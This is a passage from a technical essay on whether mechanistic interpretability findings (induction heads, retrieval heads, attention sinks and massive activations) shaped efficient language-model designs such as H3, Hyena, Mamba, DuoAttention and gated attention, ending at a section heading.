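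H3 solved both tasks almost perfectly. Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They also tried hybrids, which keep two attention layers and use the new kind of layer everywhere else:

| Layer | Accuracy on induction task | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 24.9 | not reported |
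| GSS | 6.8% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention in every layer | 100% | | 20.6 |

Without attention, H3 came much closer to the transformer's perplexity than the older designs did. In hybrids with two attention layers, H3's advantage over the older designs almost disappeared. GSS was barely above chance on the induction task, but the GSS hybrid's perplexity was within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid's, and both hybrids beat the transformer. The attention layers can presumably do the induction themselves, so it matters less whether the other layers can.

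With 1.3 billion parameters and prompts of 1,536 tokens, the H3 hybrid generated 1,240 tokens per second, compared with 520 for a transformer. But that speed comes from layers that replace the cache with a fixed-size state, which GSS also uses. H3 also came with FlashConv, software that runs these layers efficiently on GPUs. FlashConv was not based on induction heads, and a survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), calls it a direct ancestor of the GPU software behind later designs.

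Fu and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues with inspiring their tests. They describe their H3 layer as "loosely inspired by linear attention", an older variant that replaces the softmax with running sums. In an appendix, they use the two-head circuit to sketch how ordinary attention solves associative recall. They point out that the first head does approximately what a shift matrix does, and H3 uses such a matrix. So the layer and the circuit share a step, though Fu and colleagues don't say they copied it from the circuit.

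The associative recall test is also older than the research on induction heads. Fu and colleagues took it from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others, published before transformers existed. Someone could have noticed that state space models were bad at recall without knowing how attention heads do it. The induction-head research added a reason to think that such a simple task mattered for real language.

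### Hyena

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) gives interpretability a larger role. It reports relying on tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", including recall and induction, to identify three properties that make attention work well: its computation depends on the input, its parameter count doesn't grow with the length of the text, and any token can use information from any earlier one.

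Poli and colleagues built Hyena to have the same properties. It alternates between multiplying entry by entry and applying long filters that combine each token with all the earlier ones, both of which take little compute. H3 is the special case with two rounds of this. The researchers also used harder versions of the recall task to choose between designs. With a vocabulary of 10 symbols, the task tests only whether a model can do recall at all, but larger vocabularies and longer texts revealed differences between models. On texts of 131,000 tokens, Hyena recalled the right symbol 97.2% of the time and H3 0.6%.

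The main efficiency claim is that Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute, on texts of about 2,000 tokens. But in the detailed results, after 15 billion training tokens, the 355-million-parameter Hyena had used about 18% fewer operations than the transformer (3.93 × 10<sup>19</sup> versus 4.77 × 10<sup>19</sup>) and had slightly worse perplexity (9.2 versus 9.1). There was almost no saving in the smaller pair of models.

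Hyena's fewer operations also didn't save time at that length, because GPUs run its filters less efficiently than they run attention. Hyena became faster than FlashAttention, a highly optimized implementation of ordinary attention, only somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. It was twice as fast at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. These speedups were measured on single layers, and the language models Poli and colleagues trained all had fewer than a billion parameters.

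### Zoology and Based

Later in 2023, some of the same Stanford researchers tested whether recall explained the remaining gap. *Zoology* compared 17 language models, some with attention and some built from filters and multiplications like Hyena's. The attention models were better by up to 2.1 points of perplexity, and 82% of that gap came from tokens a model could have predicted by recalling an earlier part of the same text. An attention model with 70 million parameters was better at this recall than an attention-free model with 1.4 billion.

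This is stronger evidence for the test than H3 offered, because it measures recall in real text. It also showed that the earlier version of the test was too easy. Hyena could pass a task with a single question at the end, but real text requires recall in many places. *Zoology* introduced a harder task with several questions per text, which became a standard test for new architectures.

Based, a design from early 2024, grew out of this work. It combines linear attention, which summarizes the whole text in a fixed-size state, with ordinary attention over a very short window, which handles exact recall of recent tokens. Its developers reported 24 times the generation throughput of FlashAttention-2 for models with 1.3 billion parameters. As with H3, they used a recall test to guide the design, but the speed came from the small state and custom GPU software.

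Potts cites H3 and Based as cases where "the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models". That is a reasonable summary of H3's motivation. Based is a weaker example because it came most directly from measuring recall errors in language models, which didn't require knowing which heads do the recall.

### Did induction heads shape Mamba?

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, is the most influential design in this line. Dao had also co-led the work on H3. Earlier state space models applied the same matrices to every token, so they couldn't choose which tokens to store based on their content. Mamba computes parts of its update from the current token, which lets it store a name and skip the filler words after it. Gu and Dao call this selection.

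*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about where Mamba's design came from. It says induction heads provided a mechanism for in-context learning that older state space models lacked, "directly influencing the design of the Mamba architecture's selective state updates".

*Mamba* (2023) provides some support for this. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from two artificial tasks, selective copying and induction heads, and they also used both to test the finished design. In selective copying, a model has to reproduce certain tokens in order and ignore the filler between them. Mamba scored 99.8% with its selective layer. Replacing only that layer reduced accuracy to 56.4% with S4, an earlier state space layer, and 28.4% with Hyena. On the induction task, a two-layer Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens gave perfect answers on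 sequences of more than a million.

But "induction heads" here is the name of a task. Mamba has no attention heads, and nothing in its update corresponds to the previous-token head or to matching queries with keys. The selective copying task, which is unrelated to induction heads, shows the need for input-dependent updates at least as clearly. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, had also used input-dependent gates since the 1990s. The research on induction heads probably helped Gu and Dao see what was missing, but the evidence doesn't show that it directly influenced the design.

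Mamba's efficiency gain is easier to establish. Gu and Dao reported that Mamba had five times the generation throughput of similarly sized transformers, and that their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

### The H3 debate

The people arguing about H3 on the forum LessWrong in 2023 knew none of this. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as the first real example of interpretability research helping AI capabilities, a risk that its author had until then considered mostly theoretical. The post's main evidence was a sentence in which Fu and colleagues credit the induction-head paper. That sentence is the one in the appendix about ordinary attention, so it is weaker evidence than the post implies. Fu and colleagues give better evidence elsewhere in the same appendices, where they say that the induction-head paper inspired their tests.

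The author didn't expect H3 itself to become the state of the art, but saw the case as an argument against publishing most interpretability research. One commenter agreed and added that papers using interpretability to improve capabilities far outnumbered those using it for alignment.

The main reply was that researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as models grew. The commenter linked this to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more computation eventually beat designs built on human insight. Asked for exceptions besides attention, the commenter named residual connections, normalization and better ways of encoding position. The commenter also conceded that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect, so past failures are little evidence about the next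 case.

Another reply is that interpretability may not have contributed much. If researchers can find a weakness by testing a model's behaviour, they may not need to know the mechanism behind it. This objection fits H3 well, since H3's designers found the weakness with a test that was six years old.

### Do later hybrids change the answer?

H3 fell out of use without any major developer releasing a large model built on it, but companies did release models built on its descendants. Together AI released StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid of attention and Hyena layers, in December 2023. AI21 Labs released Jamba in March 2024. It has 52 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion for each token, and one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both from 2025, combine attention with Mamba's successor, Mamba-2.

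AI21 reported that the KV cache of Jamba, one of these models, takes 4 gigabytes for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32 gigabytes for Mixtral, a transformer that uses a similar number of parameters for each token. So at least the architecture from this line of work survived at scale, contrary to the claim that nothing would.

Two other hybrids from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, are less closely related to this work because their layers come mainly from research on linear attention. Moonshot reported up to 75% less cache and up to six times the generation speed on texts of a million tokens. It still tested its new layer on the multi-question recall task from *Zoology*, so that test is now used more widely than any of the layers it first helped researchers design.

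Whether this makes induction heads an exception depends on how much the test contributed to the hybrids, which nobody has measured. The GSS result suggests that a few attention layers can make up for most of a weakness in recall, even if the designers don't know about induction. Developers could have arrived at hybrids by trial and error, and the saving itself comes from having fewer layers that need a cache.

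Induction heads help explain why hybrids keep some attention. When AI21's researchers trained a pure Mamba model for comparison, it often ignored the answer format in the prompt's examples. Asked to label film reviews as positive or negative, it might answer "Very Good". The hybrid usually followed the format, and the researchers found heads in its attention layers that behaved like induction heads. They suspected that the pure model failed because it had no such heads, but they found this explanation after they had built the hybrid.

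### Retrieval heads and the KV cache

The finding about retrieval heads is much more closely connected to an efficiency gain. In April 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues studied how models answer a question when the answer is a single sentence hidden in a very long text. They scored each head by how often it copied a token from the hidden sentence while attending to that token. In every model they tested, fewer than 5% of heads did this regularly. When they disabled those heads, the models stopped finding the sentence and made up answers. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

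A retrieval head copies relevant information from far back in the context whether or not the current token has occurred before, so retrieval heads and induction heads overlap but aren't the same. Like an induction head, a retrieval head is a single component with a known role. Researchers haven't traced everything that feeds into it, so they understand it less completely than the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small.

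If only a few heads need distant text, engineers can give the others a short cache. RazorAttention and DuoAttention, two methods from 2024, do this without retraining the model's weights.

RazorAttention finds the heads with a procedure very similar to the one Olsson and colleagues used to define induction heads. It feeds the model a random token sequence repeated several times and records where each head attends. It looks for induction heads and "echo heads", which attend to earlier copies of the current token. About 15% of heads keep their full cache, and nearly all of these are induction heads. The others keep only the first few tokens and the recent ones, plus a "compensation token" that averages the dropped keys and values. RazorAttention reports that this cuts the KV cache by more than 70% with no noticeable loss of quality.

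RazorAttention is the clearest exception to the pattern. It uses a type of head that circuit researchers discovered, identifies those heads with the researchers' test, and measures the memory saved.

DuoAttention comes from the group behind StreamingLLM and finds the heads differently. For each head *i*, it mixes the output of full attention with the output of attention to only the sink tokens and recent text:

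$$\mathrm{out}_i = \alpha_i \cdot \mathrm{full}_i + (1-\alpha_i)\cdot \mathrm{streaming}_i$$

Training adjusts only the α values and leaves the model's weights frozen. It uses long artificial texts containing hidden passwords that the model has to repeat. One part of the objective keeps the model's output close to that of the original model, and another pushes every α towards zero. Heads whose α stays high need the distant text, so they keep a full cache, while the rest use StreamingLLM's small cache.

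The gains depend on how the model stores its keys and values. In Llama-2-7B, every head has its own, and about a quarter of the heads need a full cache. For models of this type, DuoAttention reduced memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 and made generation up to 2.18 times as fast. In many newer models, including Llama-3-8B, several heads share one set of keys and values. The whole group needs a full cache if any of its heads needs distant text, and about half of the groups needed one. The gains for these models were smaller, up to 1.67 times for memory and 1.50 times for speed. Combined with quantization, the method let Llama-3-8B handle a text of 3.3 million tokens on a single A100 GPU.

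DuoAttention identifies retrieval heads by measuring how much the output changes when a head loses distant text, so it needs no account of what those heads do. DuoAttention found that this worked better than choosing heads by their attention patterns. The method also relies on attention sinks, since a head with a short cache would fail without the first tokens. The gain therefore comes from both kinds of research, and circuit research contributed mainly the knowledge that long-distance copying is concentrated in a few heads.

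### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, offers a rare chance to compare ideas from both kinds of research in the same units. Volunteers try to train a model about the size of GPT-2 small to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to about 3 minutes in January 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how it then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and estimates how much time each change saved.

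One change, the smear module, saved about 1.5 seconds. It adds a small part of the previous token's vector to each token's vector before the first layer. A gate computes the amount from 12 entries of the current token's vector, and the model learned to add about 7% on average. The author reasoned that several heads in a transformer usually end up attending only to the previous token, and that attention is a wasteful way to get that token's information.

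This resembles the smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues used in 2022, but it mixes whole token vectors rather than only the keys inside each head. A previous-token head is also the first half of an induction circuit. But the author doesn't mention induction heads or cite the 2022 paper, and justifies the change only with the simpler observation about previous-token heads.

Induction may also have helped by prompting the idea of lengthening the attention windows after training. The author describes getting this idea from studying how the model perfectly predicted an odd web address, stickygooeycreamychewy.com, the second time it appeared in a text. Induction heads produce this behaviour, though the author doesn't use the term. The changes to window length saved about 4 seconds in total, and there is no separate estimate for this one.

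A gate on each attention head saved about half a second. The author explains this with research on sinks: attention has no built-in way to do nothing, and the gate greatly reduced the attention that heads gave to the first token. The author also cites the StreamingLLM paper, but for a separate change that keeps the start of each document within the model's view.

By these estimates, the circuit-related idea saved three times as much time as the sink-related one. Both savings are small, and the author calls the estimates rough and warns that some of the changes may not work in larger models. A gate that saves half a second in a three-minute run could help more or less in a model that takes months to train.

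## Did engineers need to know why outliers and sinks form?

The speedrun's attention gate came from an explanation of why sinks form, but most of the earlier engineering didn't need one. Dettmers and colleagues only needed to know how to find outlier columns to split them off, and Xiao and colleagues only needed to know that deleting four particular tokens from the cache breaks the model. Both methods would work just as well without an explanation of why training produces these columns and tokens.

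### Which came first, the use or the explanation?

Su and colleagues divide the research on sinks into three overlapping periods. From 2023 researchers mainly used sinks, from 2024 a growing number studied their causes, and from 2025 researchers worked systematically on removing them.

That is roughly when each kind of work became common, but the first explanation came earlier. In June 2023, three months before the StreamingLLM paper, *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) explained why outliers form and proposed two changes to attention that would prevent them. Part of that explanation dates from 2019, when two groups studying BERT suggested that a head attends to separators and punctuation when its function doesn't apply to the current token. They called this a no-op, a computing term for an instruction that does nothing.

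An explanation was available before most of the engineering was done, but most engineers didn't use it. Those who did were trying to get rid of outliers, and knowing the cause helps much more with that than with working around them.

### Heads that try to do nothing

Bondarenko and colleagues first found where BERT's outliers occur. More than 97% of those in two late layers were at separator markers, full stops and commas. The dimension with the most outliers belonged to the third attention head, which gave almost all its attention to the same tokens. Those tokens had value vectors close to zero, so the head added almost nothing to the residual stream.

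They proposed a chain of causes in four steps:

1. To leave a token unchanged, a head puts nearly all its attention on uninformative tokens with tiny value vectors.
2. Softmax can give the remaining tokens weights close to zero only if their scores are far below the highest score.
3. Normalization limits the size of the vectors that produce these scores, so the previous feed-forward block has to write an enormous value to create the gap.
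4. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so training keeps pushing the gap, and the outlier, to grow.

If this is right, outliers should shrink when a head can reach zero more easily. The first change, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

Setting γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1 makes any attention weight below about 0.029 exactly zero, and this reduced BERT's largest outlier from 735 to 20. With ζ raised to 1.03 instead, which allows exact ones but not exact zeros, the largest outlier was 741. This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the change that helps a head do nothing reduced the outlier.

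The second change, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the current token. The simplest version adds only about 9,400 parameters to BERT's 109 million, though Miller objected to gated attention because it adds parameters.

The researchers trained models from scratch with each change and then rounded their weights and activations to 8 bits:

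| Model and measure | Attention | Full precision | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | Ordinary | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M, perplexity | Ordinary | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer, accuracy | Ordinary | 80.75% | 69.24% |
| | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 79.77% |
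| | Gated | 81.01% | 79.82% |
| OPT-1.3B, perplexity | Ordinary | 12.13 | 989.6 |
| | Gated | 12.21 | 29.95 |

Clipped softmax made OPT-125M worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues say they don't know why. Gating worked on all three small models. It prevented most of the damage on the largest, but that model's perplexity was still 29.95, far from 12.21. SmoothQuant had already brought models more than a hundred times larger close to full quality at 8 bits without retraining. An engineer compressing a finished model therefore had little reason to choose gating, even though it had a better explanation behind it.

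### From a spike to a sink

The 2023 explanation covers why a sink might be useful to an attention head, but includes little about how the model forms one. In March 2026, Sun and colleagues at New York University traced that process through Llama and Qwen models.

It starts in an early feed-forward block. In Llama-2-7B this is the block in the second layer. These blocks multiply two transformed copies of their input together, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For the few dimensions that become massive, the output is approximately

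$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

Here *h* is the token's normalized vector, which has length √*d*, *s* is a fixed direction of length 1, and θ is the angle between them. The number λ<sub>k</sub> is very large for those few dimensions, which have nearly the same *s*. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, cos θ is around 1/64 for a vector pointing in a random direction, so *d* cos²θ is about 1. When cos θ is 0.9, *d* cos²θ is about 3,300. A token whose vector nearly aligns with *s* therefore gets an enormous value in all of these dimensions, while most tokens get almost nothing.

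The first token points in that direction because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are always 1, so the early attention blocks apply the same transformation to it whatever the word is. Full stops and line breaks point in the same direction for a similar reason, since they attend mostly to themselves in many early heads.

The residual stream then carries the spike through the middle of the model. Later blocks change those dimensions by amounts typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. In Llama-2-7B, the spike lasts until a block in the second-to-last layer adds a similar value with the opposite sign.

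Every attention block normalizes each token's vector before using it. Suppose one token has spikes of 2,000 and 1,000 and ordinary values of about 0.2 in the other dimensions, while another has spikes of 1,000 and 500. After normalization in a 4,096-dimensional model, both have values of about 57 and 29 in the two spike dimensions and almost zero everywhere else, so the attention heads receive nearly identical inputs for the two tokens.

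A head computes its keys from these normalized vectors, so the spike tokens' keys are nearly the same in every text. During training, some heads learn queries that match this constant key better than they match ordinary keys. Those heads attend to the spike token by default, which makes it a sink.

Not all of this account holds for every model. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, checked the approximation behind the squared formula in six models and found that it roughly held in only one. The paper proposes that a single input dimension sets off the spike. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is dimension 894, where the first token had a value of 8.8, while its values in all other dimensions were below 2. The paper also tested the block on random vectors. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was placed in dimension 894, but not when it was placed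 in either of two other dimensions.

In this version, too, the output grows with the square of the input once that one value is large. The two accounts differ on what triggers the spike but match on where it appears and how it travels.

### Separating spikes from sinks

Sun and colleagues then tested which parts of the design matter. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one thing at a time. They measured perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is the share of heads that give the first token a large part of their attention.

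| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: normalize each block's input (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich: also normalize each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh: limit each value separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
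| Gate for each head, same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Sandwich normalization limits what a block can add to the residual stream, so a single block can no longer write a value in the thousands. The spike shrank by 86%, but the sinks hardly changed. DynamicTanh, which doesn't normalize whole vectors, had small spikes and the most sinks.

Spikes can form without the usual feed-forward block. When the researchers replaced it with a single linear layer or with more attention, activations still reached about 640 to 690 and the sink ratio rose above 58%. The squared formula therefore describes an efficient way to produce spikes, and models learn slower ways when that one isn't available.

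The CogView team introduced sandwich normalization in 2021 for its image generator, and the method was in use for years before anyone worked out its effect on spikes and sinks. The new experiments are still useful to designers because they show that removing the spikes to make quantization easier needn't disturb the sinks. The published tables give one result per design, so small differences such as 10.0 against 10.1 may be noise.

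### What do models gain from sinks?

The oldest explanation for attention sinks is that they absorb attention a head has no use for. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found a clear example in Llama-2-7B, which they describe in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. One head in a middle layer is active on code from GitHub, but on Wikipedia articles it attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing.

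Researchers reproduced the behaviour in a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task. After the trigger characters "t", "e" and space, the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. After any other character, the next one followed fixed probabilities. The attention head learned the copying and the feed-forward block learned the probabilities. When no copying was needed, the head attended to the start marker, whose value vector had shrunk towards zero.

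Guo and colleagues argue that the two effects reinforce each other. The more attention the marker receives, the more training shrinks its value vector, and a smaller value vector makes the marker a better place for unwanted attention. When they replaced softmax with ReLU, a function that can output zeros, the sink disappeared from the artificial task.

Barbero and colleagues gave a different answer in 2025, which McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) summarize in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* as protection against over-mixing. Each attention layer adds information from other tokens to a token's vector. After dozens of layers, the tokens' vectors could become so similar that the model can no longer distinguish them, especially in long texts. A head that attends to a token with a tiny value vector mixes in very little.

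The head does the same thing in both accounts, so observing a sink can't show which is right. The accounts differ over what would go wrong without the sink. If over-mixing is the main danger, training on longer texts should produce more sinks. In the 7B experiments, raising the maximum length from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.3%, and raising it to 4,096 didn't increase the ratio further.

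Another result is harder to reconcile with over-mixing. Sun and colleagues trained a model only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of earlier text. Its sink ratio was 13.0%, compared with 46.0% for the standard model, and perplexity was the same. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. But their longest texts were only about 6,000 tokens, and over-mixing may matter more in much longer ones.

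A further account concerns massive activations and looks at training instead of prediction. During training, a gradient is the signal that determines how each weight should change. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that attention carries gradients backwards along the same routes on which it carries information forwards. For the value vector of a sink token *s*, the gradient is

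$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where *L* is the training loss, *a*<sub>ts</sub> is the attention that token *t* gives to the sink, and *g*<sub>t</sub> is the gradient of the head's output at *t*. If hundreds of later tokens attend to the first one, it collects gradients from all of them. In the models that Chen and colleagues examined, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

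Normalization divides gradients by roughly the size of the vector it receives, so a token with a massive activation passes much smaller gradients back to earlier layers. Chen and colleagues therefore see massive activations as a way to keep training stable. To test this, they used another method to weaken the gradients passing through the value vectors. The massive activations shrank but the sinks remained, even in a version that changed only the gradients.

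That is strong evidence that gradients help produce massive activations. But gradients can't be the whole cause, because in the 7B model trained only on later predictions, sinks became rarer while the largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470. If massive activations form to counteract the sinks' gradients, one would expect them to shrink as sinks become rarer.

The gradient account explains why a large activation is useful but not what stops it growing. McClendon and colleagues find that the limit comes largely from weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. In their small models, the massive activation's peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay setting, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. Sun and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction in a 7-billion-parameter model, where turning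 off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275.

Chance seems to determine which dimension carries the spike. Three training runs of the same 410-million-parameter model, differing only in their random starting point, had no overlap in their three largest dimensions, so column 1415 in Llama-2-7B probably has no special meaning.

Optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, also help cause outliers. Guo and colleagues removed the spikes, though not the sinks, from their artificial task by replacing Adam, the usual optimizer, with a simpler one. McClendon and colleagues report that another group did rely on knowing this cause, using it as a design principle to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

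### Can a model do without sinks?

The gated 7B model in the table above had few sinks and the same perplexity as the standard one. Two months later, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seemed to contradict this. It concluded that weakening sinks improves a model but removing them completely makes it worse.

They worked with an already trained model, Qwen3-4B. In every layer after the one where the massive activation appears, they set some of the first token's values to zero before attention used them, starting with the dimensions that normalization amplifies most. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 53.77 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. It scored 54.32 with 10% of the dimensions set to zero and 27.72 with all of them set to zero, which is close to the 25 expected from guessing among four answer choices.

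Setting all the values to zero is a harsher test than removing a sink, because it also erases whatever else the first token contributes. The heads had also learned to rely on that token throughout training. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with all the values set to zero, its MMLU score recovered to 52.40, and its average over five tests was 62.24, compared with 64.43 for ordinary fine-tuning. Mathematics recovered less well, with 14.59% accuracy on GSM8K compared with 20.26% for ordinary fine-tuning.

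The two findings are compatible because a model doesn't need sinks if it is trained from the start with another way for attention heads to do nothing. Sinks are hard to remove from a model trained without that alternative, so preserving them is still safer for an existing model, even now that their causes are better understood.

### Gated attention at scale

The strongest evidence in favour of removing sinks from new models comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from gates, which were already common in other neural networks, rather than from a theory of sinks. They had noticed that a published attention design kept much of its advantage when they removed everything except its gate, so they compared 30 variants, placing gates at five points in the attention block and changing how each gate worked.

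The best position was directly after each head has averaged the values:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

*Y* is the head's output for the current token, *X* is that token's normalized vector, and *W*<sub>θ</sub> contains the gate's trained weights. The sigmoid σ turns the product of *X* and *W*<sub>θ</sub> into a separate gate for each entry of *Y*. A gate near 0 switches that entry off, whatever the attention weights are. *Quantizable Transformers*, which Qiu and colleagues name as the closest earlier work, used almost the same gate, but with a single number for each head.

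They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The last column gives each model's largest activation, averaged over its layers:

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| For each entry of each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One number per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
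| On the values, before averaging | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The 201 million parameters that the best gate adds don't explain the gain. Using the same number for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and a version of the gate with one number per head added just 1.6 million parameters and did almost as well as the best gate. Gating slowed training and inference by less than 2%, and it raised scores from 58.8 to 60.8 on MMLU and from 52.9 to 55.3 on GSM8K.

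Most of the improvement in perplexity came from something other than removing the sinks. The gate shared by all heads achieved 85% of the improvement while the first token still received 30% of the attention. Normalizing each head's output, which adds almost no parameters, achieved about two thirds of it. Qiu and colleagues attribute these gains to the nonlinearity that a gate or normalization adds between the two matrices that process values in attention. Without it, the two act as a single, fairly limited matrix.

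Gating also improved perplexity less in some models without experts. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, it lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130. The gated version had a narrower feed-forward block to keep the parameter count equal. In New York University's 7B experiments, gating hardly changed perplexity.

The effect on training stability is more closely connected to the research on massive activations. Developers often want a high learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, but too high a rate makes training fail. In a deeper 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the ordinary version diverged at a maximum rate of 0.008. The gated version reached a perplexity of 7.078 at that rate, better than the ordinary version's 7.363 at a lower one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit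 training. Sandwich normalization, which also limits the spikes, prevented a similar failure in another of their tests but barely improved the result.

The most striking results came from long texts. The team first trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, the ordinary model scored 79.50 and the gated model 79.77 on RULER, a test of retrieval and reasoning over long texts. The team then extended the limit to 128,000 tokens without further training, using YaRN, a method that changes how the model encodes positions. At the new limit, the ordinary model scored 31.65 and the gated model 58.82.

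Much of that difference comes from damage the stretching did to the ordinary model. Its score at 32,000 tokens fell from 79.50 to 37.94, while the gated model's fell only to 72.88. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model's sinks depend on the original position encoding and can't adjust to the new one, but they say they have no rigorous theory for this.

All these results compare models after the same amount of training. The paper doesn't measure how much less training a gated model would need to match an ordinary one, so it shows better quality but no measured efficiency gain.

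Engineers could have found this gate without understanding sinks, and the Qwen team largely did. Bondarenko and colleagues had reached nearly the same design two years earlier by working out what function the heads served, but they tested it only on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They saw slightly better predictions at full precision in some models and declined to claim that this would hold in larger ones. The explanation led to the gate sooner, but persuading a developer to build it into a large model still required an expensive experiment.

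The explanation did help researchers choose a gate afterwards. If a sink lets a head switch off for some tokens and not others, a replacement has to depend on the current token and work separately for each head. Both groups' experiments support this. Most sinks remained when the gates were the same for every input, and also when the New York researchers computed them only from a token's position. Gates shared by all heads were also much less effective at removing sinks than separate ones.

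Qiu and colleagues released their test models, and Alibaba soon used the gate in a larger model, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025. It has an output gate on its ordinary attention layers, which are a quarter of the total. The Qwen3.5 models of 2026 kept this design. The gate may help explain why the largest activations fell so sharply from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. But the newer models also replaced three quarters of their attention layers with linear attention, and some use mixture-of-experts layers, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the gate.

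## Did the difference lie in what researchers were looking for?

Most researchers who used outliers and sinks were trying to solve a practical problem. Dettmers and colleagues wanted to fit large models on fewer GPUs, and Xiao and colleagues wanted a chatbot that could run indefinitely. When compression and streaming failed, they looked for the cause and found outliers and sinks. Findings made this way have a use from the start because they come from trying to solve a problem. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, chose sentences about Mary and John because they wanted to explain how a model completes them.

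Perhaps outliers and sinks were not inherently more useful than circuits, and engineers picked them out because they were relevant to their problems. Engineers usually don't publish odd patterns that are unrelated to the problem they are working on, so the patterns in the literature look more useful than such patterns are in general.

BERT offers a way to test this explanation, because researchers with no interest in compression found both sinks and outliers in it.

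### Heads that attend to separators

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) wanted to know what BERT had learned about grammar. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded the attention weights of its 144 heads. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of which were separator markers that BERT's input format puts at the ends of paragraphs. In layers 6 to 10, these two markers together received more than half of the attention, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would have received if the heads had spread it evenly.

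The markers gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other, which suggests they weren't collecting a summary of the text for other heads to read. To do that, they should have attended broadly to the text. Clark and colleagues also found a head that links direct objects to their verbs. For words that weren't nouns, this head mostly attended to a marker, apparently because there was no direct object to link. They then calculated how much a slight change in the attention to each token would change BERT's loss. From layer 5 on, where attention to the markers becomes high, changing it made almost no difference.

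This was an attention sink, though it didn't yet have that name, four years before StreamingLLM. But Clark and colleagues spent most of the paper on grammar. They found, for example, a head that matches words like "the" to their nouns with 94% accuracy. They proposed no engineering use for any of their findings. They mention new evidence that engineers could remove many heads without much harm, but they took it to mean that there might be little to explain about some heads.

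### Two dimensions BERT cannot lose

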